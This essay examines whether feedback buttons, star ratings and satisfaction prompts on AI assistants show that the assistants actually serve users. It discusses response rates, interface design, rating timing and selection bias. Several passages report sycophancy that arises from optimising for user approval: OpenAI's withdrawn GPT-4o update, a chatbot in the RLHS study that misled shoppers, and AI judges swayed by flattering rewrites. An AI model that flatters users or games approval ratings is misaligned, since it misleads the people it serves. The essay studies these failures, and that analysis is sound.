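# Thumbs, stars and satisfaction prompts as evidence that an AI assistant serves its users

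## What feedback buttons record

Most AI assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot invite users to judge their answers, usually with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each one. Some products also ask for a star rating, ask a short question at the end of a session, or show two answers and ask which is better. These are all explicit feedback, meaning judgements that users give on purpose. Developers also collect implicit feedback by inferring satisfaction from behaviour, such as when the user rephrases the question, thanks the assistant, or leaves. Companies cite explicit feedback as evidence that a product works, and they use it to change the product.

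In an early and much-repeated example, Microsoft added an AI chat assistant to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023 and reported on the first seven days of testing a little over a week later. Its blog post, *The new Bing & Edge*, described feedback on the answers as "mostly positive", with "71% of you giving the AI-powered answers a 'thumbs up.'" The testers were a "select set of people" in a limited preview that covered more than 169 countries. The post does not give the number of ratings or answers.

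Reporters who had only Microsoft's blog post to go on interpreted its 71% figure differently. The headline of Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2023) refers to 71% of searchers, while Search Engine Land's *Microsoft* refers to 71% of searches. Knight, in *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days of testing*, described it as 71 percent of users. Kniskern (2023), in *Microsoft plans changes based on feedback for Bing Chat*, took it as a 71% positive rating from the thumbs buttons.

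These readings can give very different figures. If 500 people ask 10,000 questions in a week, and 25 of them rate a total of 100 answers, 71 up and 29 down, the positive share (thumbs-up divided by all thumbs) is 71%. The response rate, the share of answers that receive any explicit feedback, is 1%. The share of all answers with a thumbs-up is 0.71%, and at most 5% of the people have given one. Dashboards usually show the positive share, and Kniskern's reading is probably right, since users of assistants leave most answers unrated. Microsoft's wording is ambiguous, though, and in a hand-picked group of early testers, 71% might conceivably have pressed thumbs-up at least once.

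Even on the most likely reading, the number measures clicks on single answers. Microsoft reported in the same post that chats of 15 or more questions could become repetitive or take on a tone its designers had not intended, and that the assistant struggled with live sports scores. If a tester clicked thumbs-up on the third answer and gave up in annoyance at the sixteenth, the thumbs-up would still count.

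### The forms of explicit feedback

Thumbs are the simplest form of feedback button. The software company Unity labels them "Good Response" and "Bad Response" in its assistant for developers. According to Unity's *Provide feedback*, a click immediately sends and saves the rating, and users can then add a comment.

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes ChatGPT's feedback buttons as they were in May 2023. Clicking either thumb opened a text window with tick-boxes modelled on "helpful, honest, and harmless", a common summary of what developers want from a model. ChatGPT also asked users who regenerated an answer whether the new one was better, the same or worse. By May 2024, a thumbs-down brought up a set of ready-made reasons instead of the open text box, and ChatGPT asked some users to choose between two answers. Users could not change a rating after sending it,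 even if they later found that the advice was wrong.

Cooper and Zafiroglu also surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, recruited largely because they had sent feedback. The thumbs had been used by 76.0%, while 62.9% had compared a regenerated answer with the original and 29.0% had written a comment. The researchers stress that the sample does not represent ChatGPT's users, but the order is consistent with people mostly giving the feedback that takes the least effort. Those who wrote comments mainly wanted to improve the system's performance, and few wanted to raise social or ethical concerns. Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this to the interface's design, but a survey of this kind cannot rule out that these users simply cared about performance.

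Forms that ask for a reason add detail, but often only for negative ratings. In *Generative AI feedback*, a guideline from Cloudscape, Amazon's design system for web interfaces, a thumbs-down opens a dialogue with a question, a set of options and an optional text field. A developer who follows this pattern learns why people disliked an answer, but can't tell whether a thumbs-up was for accuracy, speed or friendliness.

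Star ratings usually apply to more than a single answer. The workplace assistant from the company Moveworks sends employees a message asking them to rate their overall satisfaction from one to five stars. Moveworks' *CSAT in Copilot* (CSAT stands for customer satisfaction) explains that the message goes only to people who have used the assistant in the previous eight days, and at most once every 180 days. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants, users give stars at the end of a conversation. *How to Add CSAT Surveys to Custom Topics in Copilot Studio*, a developer's guide, warns that answering the survey does not mark the session as resolved. The developer has to set the outcome separately, or the analytics will count the conversation as abandoned even if the user gave it five stars.

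A session prompt is a short question about a stretch of work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sometimes asks "How is Claude doing this session?" According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company records only the rating, including a choice of "Dismiss", treats it as "a simple product satisfaction metric" and does not train models on the responses. An optional second question asks for permission to look at the transcript. Benenson's *Introducing* (2026) describes Code Canary, a public tool for rating coding assistants, which instead asks developers after each session whether the assistant completed the task, how good the code was and how many corrections it needed. A developer could enjoy a session and still report that the assistant did not complete the task.

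Some feedback prompts ask users to choose between two answers instead of rating one on a scale. *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, quotes ChatGPT's wording, "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT. Which response do you prefer?" Its writer deletes the chat whenever the prompt appears. *Stupid Feature*, another post on the forum, complains that its writer had several times received two wrong answers and had to pick one. The choice records which answer the user picked but not how good it was, so the better of two bad answers is recorded the same way as the better of two good ones.

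### From the click to the log

When the future owner of a small café asks an assistant to review her business plan and presses thumbs-up, the company can store as little as a label and a time. In GitLab's *Phase 1 DAP User Feedback*, a design document for the assistant in its software-development platform, the click adds a feedback type (thumbs-up or thumbs-down) and a timestamp to the data GitLab already keeps on each chat. The document also sketches a later "sentiment score" that would combine the thumb with the time the user took to give it, the first and last actions in the chat, the response time and the tools the assistant called. Because this score would mix explicit and implicit feedback, readers couldn't tell how much of it came from users' stated opinions.

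Other companies keep far more. According to Google's *Feedback*, Google records the following in Google AI Studio, a site where developers try out its models: the rating, any categories and comments, the prompts and responses, files the user uploaded, and the model that produced the answer and its settings. For a side-by-side vote, Google also stores the options the user saw, which are needed to interpret the vote. When a user gives a thumb rating in the Claude app, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* Anthropic detaches the feedback from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that when a user gives feedback, the company may train on the whole conversation even if the user has opted out of training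 in general.

The people who read the ratings may see much less than the company holds. Microsoft's *Feedback Analyzer* is a software project that fills gaps in Copilot Studio. One of the gaps it lists is that the makers of an assistant could see the thumbs but not the question, the answer or who gave the rating. They could therefore count complaints but not investigate them.

In all of these designs, the thumb itself records neither the reason for it nor what happened afterwards. If the café owner comes back in six months to ask about closing the business, she starts a new conversation, and in Anthropic's case, a privacy rule prevents the company from linking the two. That rule is good for her, but it also means the record of her thumbs-up will never include the outcome.

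### What companies do with the record

Feedback is used most visibly in dashboards. Microsoft (2026) announced a "satisfaction rate" for the analytics dashboard of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. The rate combines thumbs ratings from the past 28 days and appears in a tab named "Impact". Microsoft's (2025) roadmap entry for the metric described it as a way to understand "how users perceive Copilot value". Managers who pay for the software will look at that tab, and its name could lead them to treat clicks as evidence of benefit. Copilot Studio's average star score is also easy to misread, because it covers only sessions in which the customer answered the survey, according to Microsoft's *Analyze your copilot's customer satisfaction metrics (preview)*.

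Developers also use feedback from A/B tests to decide which version of a model to release. They give a new version to randomly chosen users and compare those users' behaviour with that of everyone else. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes small tests of this kind before a launch, in which the company looks at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Because the users are chosen at random, the two groups are alike on average in temperament, skill and readiness to click. A gap between their ratings therefore comes either from the new version or from chance, and larger groups reduce the effect of chance. But the new version can also change who clicks. If a chattier model prompts contented users who never used to rate anything to start clicking thumbs up, its share of positive ratings can rise without anyone being better off.

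Training uses the recorded feedback more directly. OpenAI describes giving a model a prompt, rating its responses with scores called reward signals, and updating the model to produce more responses like those that scored well. According to OpenAI, the signals reflect several questions, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The relative weights of the signals shape the resulting model.

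The weights can determine which response scores higher. Suppose the total score is a weighted average of correctness and liking, with weight *w* on liking and 1 − *w* on correctness. A candid review of the café plan scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for liking, for a total of 0.9 − 0.4*w*. A flattering review scores 0.6 and 0.9, for a total of 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering review scores higher when *w* exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43, so raising the weight on liking can train a model to flatter even if no one intends it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o, for which it had added thumbs as a reward signal, because the model had become markedly more sycophantic, meaning prone to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or candour.

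User feedback can also make an assistant more accurate. Cooper and Zafiroglu recount that OpenAI used feedback from ChatGPT users who had noticed false answers, along with further comparisons between answers, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to fabrication than its predecessor. A reward model is a program that learns from human judgements to predict how people would rate new answers.

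The last use is personalization, where a person's ratings shape what they get next. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) presented a feature that did research overnight and delivered updates each morning. Thumbs on those updates helped steer later ones, and users could view and delete their past feedback. A thumbs-up there amounted to a request for more of the same, which a click can convey much more easily than a judgment of quality. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, the company moved to retire the feature in 2026 in favour of scheduled tasks.

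The four uses need different degrees of accuracy. Personalization requires only that the person meant the click. An A/B test can tolerate considerable error if the error is the same in both groups. A dashboard meant to show satisfaction also needs the level to be right. Training needs the most accuracy because it pushes the model toward whatever answers score highly, including those that do so by mistake.

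### Three senses of serving the user

Whether a thumbs-up is evidence that an assistant served its user depends on what "served" means, and people who quote satisfaction figures tend to mix three meanings. The user may be pleased while reading the answer, may have accomplished the task they brought to the assistant, or may approve of the answer after they have had time to reflect and know what it left out.

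Suppose a café owner asks an assistant to review her business plan, which she has to send to the bank by Friday. The plan assumes that every table will fill four times at lunch, which is unrealistic for that street. The assistant praises the concept, tidies the prose, puts the forecast in the bank's format and leaves the lunch figure alone. The owner is delighted and presses thumbs-up. She applies on time and the bank lends her the money, so she has also accomplished her task. The following spring the café is losing money every week, and when she rereads the review, she wishes the assistant had stopped her. If it had opened with the lunch figure, she might well have pressed thumbs-down, missed the deadline and been grateful a year later.

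Approval on reflection is also different from a good outcome. If the figures had been sound and a year of roadworks had ruined the café, she could still reasonably think the review was a good one. Her approval on reflection depends on whether she would endorse the answer knowing what the assistant could have told her at the time.

*The Thumbs-Down on the Right Answer* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, describes a code reviewer that flags a real bug and a calendar assistant that correctly reports no free slot before Friday. Both get a thumbs-down because, according to the post, the button measures "the conjunction of quality and palatability". These cases are illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens, and OpenAI holds that a thumbs-down usually does mean something went wrong. Most thumbs-downs may mark bad answers while correct but unwelcome answers are still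 rated lower than they should be.

Most of the feedback described above measures the first sense, whether the user is pleased now. Benenson's question about completion and the separate outcome setting in Copilot Studio concern the task. Almost nothing records what users think on reflection. A star message every 180 days comes late enough, but it covers the assistant as a whole, and the employee may have forgotten the one answer that mattered. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is closer to reflection but still falls short, since a user can stay satisfied for years with an answer whose flaw never comes to light.

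### Four premises

People who treat a share of positive feedback, such as Bing's 71%, as proof that an assistant serves its users make four assumptions, usually without stating them.

1. The people who rate resemble the people who stay silent. If they differ, or if people rate a different sort of answer from the sort they leave alone, the figure suffers from selection bias, and more clicks of the same kind will not cure it.
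2. The rating would repeat. The same person, shown the same answer on another day, would press the same button. Researchers call this test-retest reliability.
3. The rating reflects the whole exchange, and not just its last few lines or the mood the user was in when the buttons caught their eye.
4. Liking tracks benefit. This is a question of validity, of whether a rating measures what its readers take it to measure, and here that means how well the assistant served the user in all three senses.

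Each premise is a factual claim about how people behave, and the evidence below puts each to the test.

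## Choosing the question, the scale and the moment to ask

Anyone who adds a feedback button to an assistant has to decide what users will rate, how to word the request, what scale to offer, when to ask and whether to ask a follow-up question. Mistakes in these decisions are hard to correct later, because analysis can't recover opinions that users had no way to give.

### What users rate

Ratings of single answers are the easiest to act on, because the developer can open the answer and look for the fault. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a plugin that lets people share their AI chats for research. Users can give a thumbs up or down to each response as it arrives, or to the conversation as a whole. The plugin's developers consider ratings of each response more detailed, and sometimes easier to give because the user doesn't have to go back over the conversation.

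When a job takes several turns, it is better to ask for a rating of the whole conversation than of each answer. If an assistant misreads a request twice and then gets it right, the user might give the three answers two thumbs down and one thumbs up, but would probably give the conversation a thumbs up.

The response rate also depends on whether it is counted by turn or by conversation. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers nine weeks of use of Cider Chat, a programming assistant at Google. A sample of 372 users had about 6,300 conversations containing about 36,000 turns. They rated about 200 turns in about 120 conversations, so the response rate was 0.6% by turn and 2% by conversation. Since some conversations received several thumbs, a developer who treats the 200 ratings as separate opinions will overestimate how precise the share of positive ratings is.

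A rating of the whole product reflects speed, price and everything else about the user's experience. It may help a manager decide whether to renew a contract, but it won't help a developer decide which answers to fix. Researchers often ask about each aspect separately instead. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), 20 people did writing tasks with ChatGPT and with a version that had extra aids for giving feedback, then compared the two separately on ease of giving feedback, quality of the conversation and quality of the finished text.

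Users' comments can show that the designers chose the wrong thing to rate. If people who press thumbs-down under an answer then write about the login page, they are using the button to rate the product.

### The wording

"Good response", "Was this helpful?" and "Did this solve your problem?" collect different information. "Good response" calls for a verdict on the text, which a reader can give immediately. "Was this helpful?" is about the effect on the user, who may have to guess. "Did this solve your problem?" is about the result of the task, which users only know once they have tried the answer. If most people click yes within five seconds of receiving instructions that take ten minutes to follow, they are predicting that the instructions will work, and timestamps on the clicks are enough to show this.

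Satisfaction can be a poor guide to whether the assistant did what the user asked. In *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* (2025), people rated whole programs that AI tools had written for them, with an average satisfaction of 2.8. Satisfaction had almost no correlation with unmet requirements (−0.02), though most ratings were near the middle of the scale, and so little variation makes a correlation hard to detect. Nine participants did say they were less satisfied when code failed to run straight away, so they seem to have reacted to failures they could see.

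People also have to guess what a button is for. In the user tests described in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily chose the thumbs in scenarios with an unhelpful or irrelevant answer. When the scenario involved a potentially harmful answer, or what they saw as a technical fault, some looked for another way to report it, especially if they thought the thumbs only counted votes. A flag next to the thumbs confused some participants, who couldn't see how it differed from a thumbs-down. These failures are hard to spot, because the dashboard looks the same whether there were no harmful answers or users just didn't report them through the thumbs.

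### Absolute ratings and comparisons

Thumbs and stars are absolute ratings because the user judges one thing on its own, while choosing between two answers is a comparative judgement. In tests, participants mostly preferred thumbs to the alternatives. They found a five-star scale unclear in scope, and one complained of "too many shades of gray".

Stars would carry more information than thumbs if everyone used the steps in the same way, but some people are stricter than others. A simple model treats user *i*'s rating of answer *j* as

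*r*ᵢⱼ = *q*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ + noise,

where *q* is the quality of the answer and *b* is the user's leniency. Suppose a strict user would give two answers 2 and 3 stars, and a lenient user would give the same answers 4 and 5. They agree completely about which is better. But if the strict user happens to rate only the better answer and the lenient user only the worse one, the worse answer wins by 4 stars to 3.

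When one person compares two answers, the model subtracts one rating from the other, leaving *q*₁ − *q*₂ plus noise. The person's leniency cancels out, which is the main argument for comparisons. The overall level of quality also cancels out, so a choice between two bad answers looks the same as a choice between two good ones. A team that relies only on comparisons can see each new version beat the last without learning that users still find most answers useless.

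*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which fifteen experts in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories, scored 150 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. The experts agreed more when comparing. Kendall's *W*, which is 0 when there is no agreement and 1 when everyone ranks the items identically, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, and the advantage remained when the number of judgements was equalized. The researchers still needed the scores, because the comparisons gave an order without a meaningful scale. They used paintings whose scores the experts agreed on to fix what a 3 or a 4 meant. Trained experts judging paintings differ greatly from people chatting with an assistant, but users also vary in strictness, so comparisons would probably produce more agreement among them too, even if the advantage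 is not the same size.

Experiments that vary the feedback format in a working chat assistant seem to be scarce. One of the closest is *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), written in 2022. It assigned 30 people to each combination of six interfaces and two tasks. In one task, people steered a news summarizer by judging its summaries until they were satisfied or had done 20 rounds. Their final satisfaction averaged 57.0 out of 100 for those who rated one summary at a time on a slider, 63.8 for those who chose between two, and 73.7 for those who ranked several with ties allowed.

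The gap between the slider and the pairs is about a third of a standard deviation, and the researchers could not distinguish it from chance. The gap between pairs and ranking is about half a standard deviation, which was significant in a direct test but not in a broader model that included the other interfaces. The formats also used different optimization algorithms, so some of the difference could come from better summaries, although the researchers ran benchmarks to check that the algorithms performed equally well. There is clearer evidence that people using the single slider needed more rounds than those choosing between pairs.

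Whether people can declare a tie affects the result of a comparison. When Ou and colleagues made people rank summaries strictly, they ticked "I don't know" significantly more often than people who could declare a tie. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators read pairs of dialogues and judged which assistant the user would find more satisfying. They answered "About the same" in 22% of 350 ratings. If a product doesn't offer that option, people who see no difference have to pick a side. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people prefer a new version, 28 prefer the old one and 22 see no difference. If the 22 pick at random, the new version's share falls from 64% of the people with a preference to about 61% of everyone. If they tend to pick the answer on the left, the result also depends on the layout, unless the product randomizes the sides.

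Users comparing two responses can also be asked how strongly they prefer one. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) chose from five options, from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first said "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had said "slightly better", though with 75 repeated comparisons the difference could be due to chance. The researchers kept only the stronger preferences for testing models. The extra options take users very little effort, and they give analysts a reason to give some votes more weight than others.

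### AI models as raters

Developers also use AI models as stand-ins for human raters, and the choice of format affects their judgments too. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open models judge pairs of answers, then rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked again. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing pairs, but in 9% when scoring each answer separately. When the answers were of equal quality, the models tied 85% to 93% of them in separate scoring and 2% to 7% in pairs. The two AI judges in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* also rarely called ties, doing so in 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs, compared with the 22% for people.

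Comparisons made the painting experts more consistent and made AI judges easier to mislead. The same group of raters could show both effects if they agreed because they all liked the same confident tone. But Tripathi and colleagues used only AI judges, so their 35% does not estimate how often a person would switch.

### Ratings that creep upward

Even a well-chosen scale can become uninformative over time. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers for remote jobs and rate them afterwards. The share of jobs with a five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. By then the ratings did little to distinguish excellent freelancers from adequate ones.

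To check whether freelancers had simply improved, the researchers used a period when the marketplace also collected private ratings, which freelancers and future employers could not see. The private ratings fell while the public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the person again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. Employers who called the work "terrible" in their written comments gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. From the comments, the researchers estimate that more than half of the overall rise was inflation.

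Filippas and colleagues argue that ratings rise because employers don't want to damage a freelancer's prospects or deal with an angry one, so they round up. As more employers do this, four stars begins to look like a bad rating and does more damage, so people become reluctant to give that too. The marketplace later began to show future employers an average of each freelancer's private ratings, without revealing who had given them. The private ratings started rising immediately, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. All this happened despite a high response rate, with 81.8% of eligible employers leaving feedback over the marketplace's history.

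This mechanism should be much weaker for AI assistants, because nobody loses a job over a thumbs-down. The researchers suggest that ratings of products on Amazon are more spread out for the same reason. An assistant's ratings can still drift in either direction, for example downward if users get used to good answers and become harder to please. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of thumbs on Claude's answers were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November, with 42,857 ratings in each month. With that many ratings, the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could come from a change in the model, in the people who clicked or in their standards. A developer can check for a change in standards by keeping a fixed set of old answers and asking new users to rate them every few months. If the same answers get lower ratings than before, users' standards have probably risen.

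Anchoring happens when a number already in view pulls people's judgement towards it. Ou and colleagues cite earlier work that lists it among the reasons people's ratings change over time. An assistant that displays "94% found this helpful" beside the buttons, or a star widget that starts at five, gives users an anchor before they have formed an opinion. Ratings that bunch around the displayed figure are one sign of anchoring. The remedy is to show no ratings, including the user's own earlier ones, until the user has answered. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* hid people's previous choices when it asked them to judge the pairs again.

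### When to ask

People asked to rate an answer straight away still remember it but don't yet know whether it worked. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured how much this timing matters in a study with 200 people. Each participant had to find a product with a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, and could learn about the options only by asking a shopping chatbot. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. The researchers then told buyers whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

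Half the participants used a chatbot trained to earn good ratings right after the chat, and the rest used one trained on ratings that took simulated outcomes into account. The average ratings right after the chat were almost level, at 3.74 for the first chatbot and 3.69 for the second. After people learned the outcome, the averages were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% with the first chatbot and 23% with the second.

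The experiment was built to produce this contrast, so a drop of more than a point shouldn't be expected from an ordinary assistant. It does show that two assistants can get nearly equal immediate ratings even when one serves its users far worse. Late ratings can mislead too, since people who know the outcome may blame the assistant for bad luck. That mattered little here, because whether the purchase worked out depended largely on whether the chatbot had described the product truthfully.

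### The follow-up question

A follow-up question is worth asking if the answer could change what the developer does. *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of giving feedback to models that handle both images and text. Detailed written feedback and word-by-word corrections produced the most accurate models, but yes-or-no judgements also did well and took people much less effort. Developers could therefore ask most users only for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and ask a few for more detail. They should follow up on some of the thumbs-up ratings as well as the thumbs-down ones.

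### A coding answer rated at three moments

Suppose a scientist asks an assistant for a script that averages a year of temperature readings. The script is short and clearly commented, and she presses thumbs-up. An hour later she runs it and it crashes, because it looks for a column that isn't in her file. If the rating prompt had come after she ran it, she would have pressed thumbs-down.

Running the code doesn't catch every mistake. Her sensors write −999 when they fail, and another script might run without errors but include those values in the average. She would find out only by checking the result against a figure she already trusted. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) suggests that many people stop after running the code. Of the researchers' accounts of how they checked AI code, 52.8% mention running it and 7.5% mention comparing the output with a previous result.

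The timing of a rating request can reverse a decision about which version to launch. Suppose version A writes 100 scripts, of which 70 work, 20 crash and 10 run but give a wrong average. Version B explains its code more attractively, but only 50 of its 100 scripts work, while 40 crash and 10 give a wrong average. Suppose also that everyone rates, and that users who have run a script press thumbs-up for 90% of scripts that seem to work and 10% of those they know have failed.

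| When users rate | What they know | Positive share, A | Positive share, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On reading the script | How it looks | 85% (assumed) | 90% (assumed) |
| After running it | Whether it crashes | 74% | 58% |
| After checking the result | Whether it is right | 66% | 50% |

A developer who asks users for feedback as soon as they read the script would launch B. Showing them the two scripts side by side at that moment wouldn't help, since they would probably still choose B.

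When the assistant works inside a code editor and can see that the script has run, the developer can wait until then to ask for a rating. Otherwise, a follow-up such as "Have you run it yet?" lets the developer separate first impressions from ratings based on running the script. Waiting makes the responses less representative, because some people will have left by then, and those whose script crashed have more reason to come back and complain. Asking a random sample of users, and following up with those who don't reply, reduces this problem.

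## Who gives feedback and who stays silent

Most assistants show feedback buttons to everyone instead of surveying a random sample of users, so the ratings cover only the people who chose to click and the answers they chose to rate. How much this misleads a developer depends on how many people click and how they differ from those who don't.

### How many answers get a rating

Few response rates are public, and they come from very different products. *Reading Between the Lines* reports that users of Google's Cider Chat gave feedback on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. The paper sampled only people who had made more than ten requests in nine weeks, a threshold based on median use, so these figures leave out roughly half of the tool's users. The excluded users may give feedback more or less often, and programmers at one company may not resemble the general public.

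*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives no response rate for the consumer product, but its figures allow a rough estimate. In a sample of one in 10,000 conversations from June 2024 to June 2025, about 60,000 answers had both a thumb and a further message from the user, which scales up to about 600 million rated answers. Users sent 451 million messages a day at the start of that period and 2.6 billion at the end, or something like 500 billion in all, so the response rate was near 0.1%. The true rate is probably higher, because the count leaves out thumbs on the last answer of a conversation. Of the thumbs in the sample, 86% were up.

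The highest figures come from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public in August 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that 31% of its users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that 19% of conversations and about 4% of the bot's messages received one. These users were adults in the United States who were trying a research demonstration and had agreed to share their chats. They probably felt more obliged to give feedback than people using an assistant to finish a task.

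Users who ignore the buttons often show what they think in their next message. *WildFeedback* (2024) looked for such feedback in 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. Users expressed dissatisfaction in about 9% of them and satisfaction in 4%. In Cider Chat, about 7% of turns carried negative sentiment and 1% positive. *Reading Between the Lines* suggests that users need to complain to get a better answer but gain nothing by praising a good one. ChatGPT's users mostly did the opposite with the buttons, giving more praise than complaints. The products differ too much for a strict comparison, but a developer who reads only the thumbs could easily miss most of the complaints.

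### The survey of ChatGPT users

Cooper and Zafiroglu posted their May 2023 survey on chatbot feedback to their own social media accounts, forums popular with programmers and AI enthusiasts, and a Discord server for ChatGPT users. To reach people outside the AI world, they also recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, where they first asked candidates whether they used chatbots and had submitted feedback. The recruitment partly explains why 76% of respondents had used the thumbs, so that figure would be misleading as a response rate.

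Of the 526 respondents, more than three quarters were aged 18 to 34 and 63% were men. Just over half lived in continental Europe and only 4.5% in North America. Most used ChatGPT at least once a week, 41% had used AI or data-science tools before ChatGPT, and 21% worked or had worked in the field.

Young men were most of the users, so their share of the survey doesn't show that they are more likely than others to give feedback. Chatterji and colleagues found that about 80% of ChatGPT's active users in its first few months had typically masculine first names, among names they could classify. If anything, the survey's respondents were less male than ChatGPT's users. Age is harder to compare. Users aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of messages from adults who gave their age, but that figure comes from 2024 and 2025 and counts messages, not people. The respondents' experience with AI and the shortage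 of North Americans among them are more likely to set them apart from ordinary users.

Of the 400 respondents who had used the thumbs, 53% said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT, and only 12% said they did so rarely. Those answers are hard to reconcile with a response rate near 0.1%. One thumb in a long session would count as feedback for that session, which explains some of the gap. The respondents were also unusually keen, and people may remember clicking more often than they did. Cooper and Zafiroglu could not check this because they had no access to the click records.

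The survey gives motives only for the 152 people who had written a comment, so it doesn't show why people press a thumb without writing anything. Asked about their latest comment, respondents could tick several reasons and then name the main one, which counted double. "To contribute to AI development" came first with 159 points, followed by comments on their own use of the system (94), technical problems (74), suggestions for new features (73) and social or ethical concerns (32). Many of these people were volunteering for a project they believed in, and someone with that motive might rate an answer to help the developers even when the answer made little difference to them. Only 11% of those who had commented had received a follow-up from OpenAI. Even so, 79% of all respondents expected to give feedback in future.

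Seventy-eight people who had never given feedback through ChatGPT's interface explained why:

| Reason for silence | People |
|---|---|
| Did not know about the feedback option | 27 |
| Not enough time or interest | 21 |
| Satisfied, and felt no need | 17 |
| Unsure how to give feedback | 7 |
| Dissatisfied, but did not expect feedback to help | 1 |
| Other | 5 |

Only 18 of the 78 people who had not given feedback gave a reason that reflects an opinion of the assistant. This small group was left over from a search for people who did give feedback, so the proportions may be quite different among ordinary users. The result is still a reason not to count silence as approval. The most common reason was never having noticed the buttons, which a developer could address by making them easier to see.

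Cooper and Zafiroglu blame the interface for the focus on performance and conclude that it also discourages feedback from groups. They think it appeals most to frequent users who know something about AI. In their view, companies should hold continuing discussions with the public, including people who don't use these systems, about what the systems are for, instead of trying to get more people to press the same buttons.

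The survey only modestly supports the claim about who finds the buttons appealing. Daily users were more likely to have given thumbs ratings, but the association was weak (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1). Age, gender and training in AI had no detectable association with giving them. But 84% of the sample had given feedback of some kind, which left few silent users for comparison, so the survey could have missed real differences. The argument about public discussion doesn't depend on who clicks the buttons, because the buttons give users no way to talk to each other.

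The survey was also answered by volunteers, so it probably overrepresents people who like giving feedback, the same bias it was meant to study. Payment through Prolific may have drawn in some who don't. Cooper and Zafiroglu accept that their sample doesn't represent even the users who give feedback.

### Selection by person, by topic and by quality

Raters can differ from other users in who they are, what they ask about, and how good or bad an answer has to be before they click. All three differences can occur in the same product.

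Selection by person occurs when some people rate far more answers than others. Suppose 100 people each receive 20 answers. Two people rate every answer, giving 40 thumbs, and ten others rate one answer each. The developer has 50 thumbs, 80% of them from two people. Counting each rater equally would stop those two from dominating the result, but it would not show what the 88 people who rated nothing thought.

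Selection by topic happens when users rate some kinds of request more often than others. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that prompts followed by positive feedback were slightly lower in quality and more toxic than randomly chosen ones. The study inferred this feedback from users' later messages, so the result may not apply to thumbs ratings.

Satisfaction seems to vary greatly with the kind of request. Chatterji and colleagues used an AI model to judge from users' next messages whether an interaction was good or bad. Interactions labelled good outnumbered those labelled bad by more than seven to one for what they call self-expression, which covers small talk, personal reflection and role play. The ratio was 2.7 to one for technical help and 1.7 to one for making or analysing images and other media. The labels are unreliable, since the model agreed only slightly with human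 annotators, who didn't agree much with each other. But if the differences are even roughly right, and people who chat about their lives also rate responses more often than people who ask for pictures, the share of positive ratings will overstate how satisfied users are overall.

Selection by quality is the hardest to detect. A developer can see from the logs which people and topics are missing from the ratings, but someone has to judge the unrated answers to learn whether they were better or worse than the rated ones. Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each message in samples of BlenderBot 3's rated and unrated messages, and took the majority view.

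Across the whole deployment, users rated an estimated 3.3% of the messages that crowdworkers considered good and 6.8% of those they considered bad, so bad messages were about 2.1 times as likely to receive a rating. These estimates weight each sample by the number of messages it represents. The crowdworkers were judging other people's conversations, so they may have missed what annoyed or pleased the user.

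In the same figures, crowdworkers approved of about 82% of all the bot's messages and about 68% of the messages that users rated. Users gave a thumbs-up to only 48% of the messages they rated. Selection by quality therefore accounts for about 14 points of the 34-point gap between 82% and 48%. The other 20 points come from users and crowdworkers judging the same messages differently, and that difference would remain even after a perfect correction for silence.

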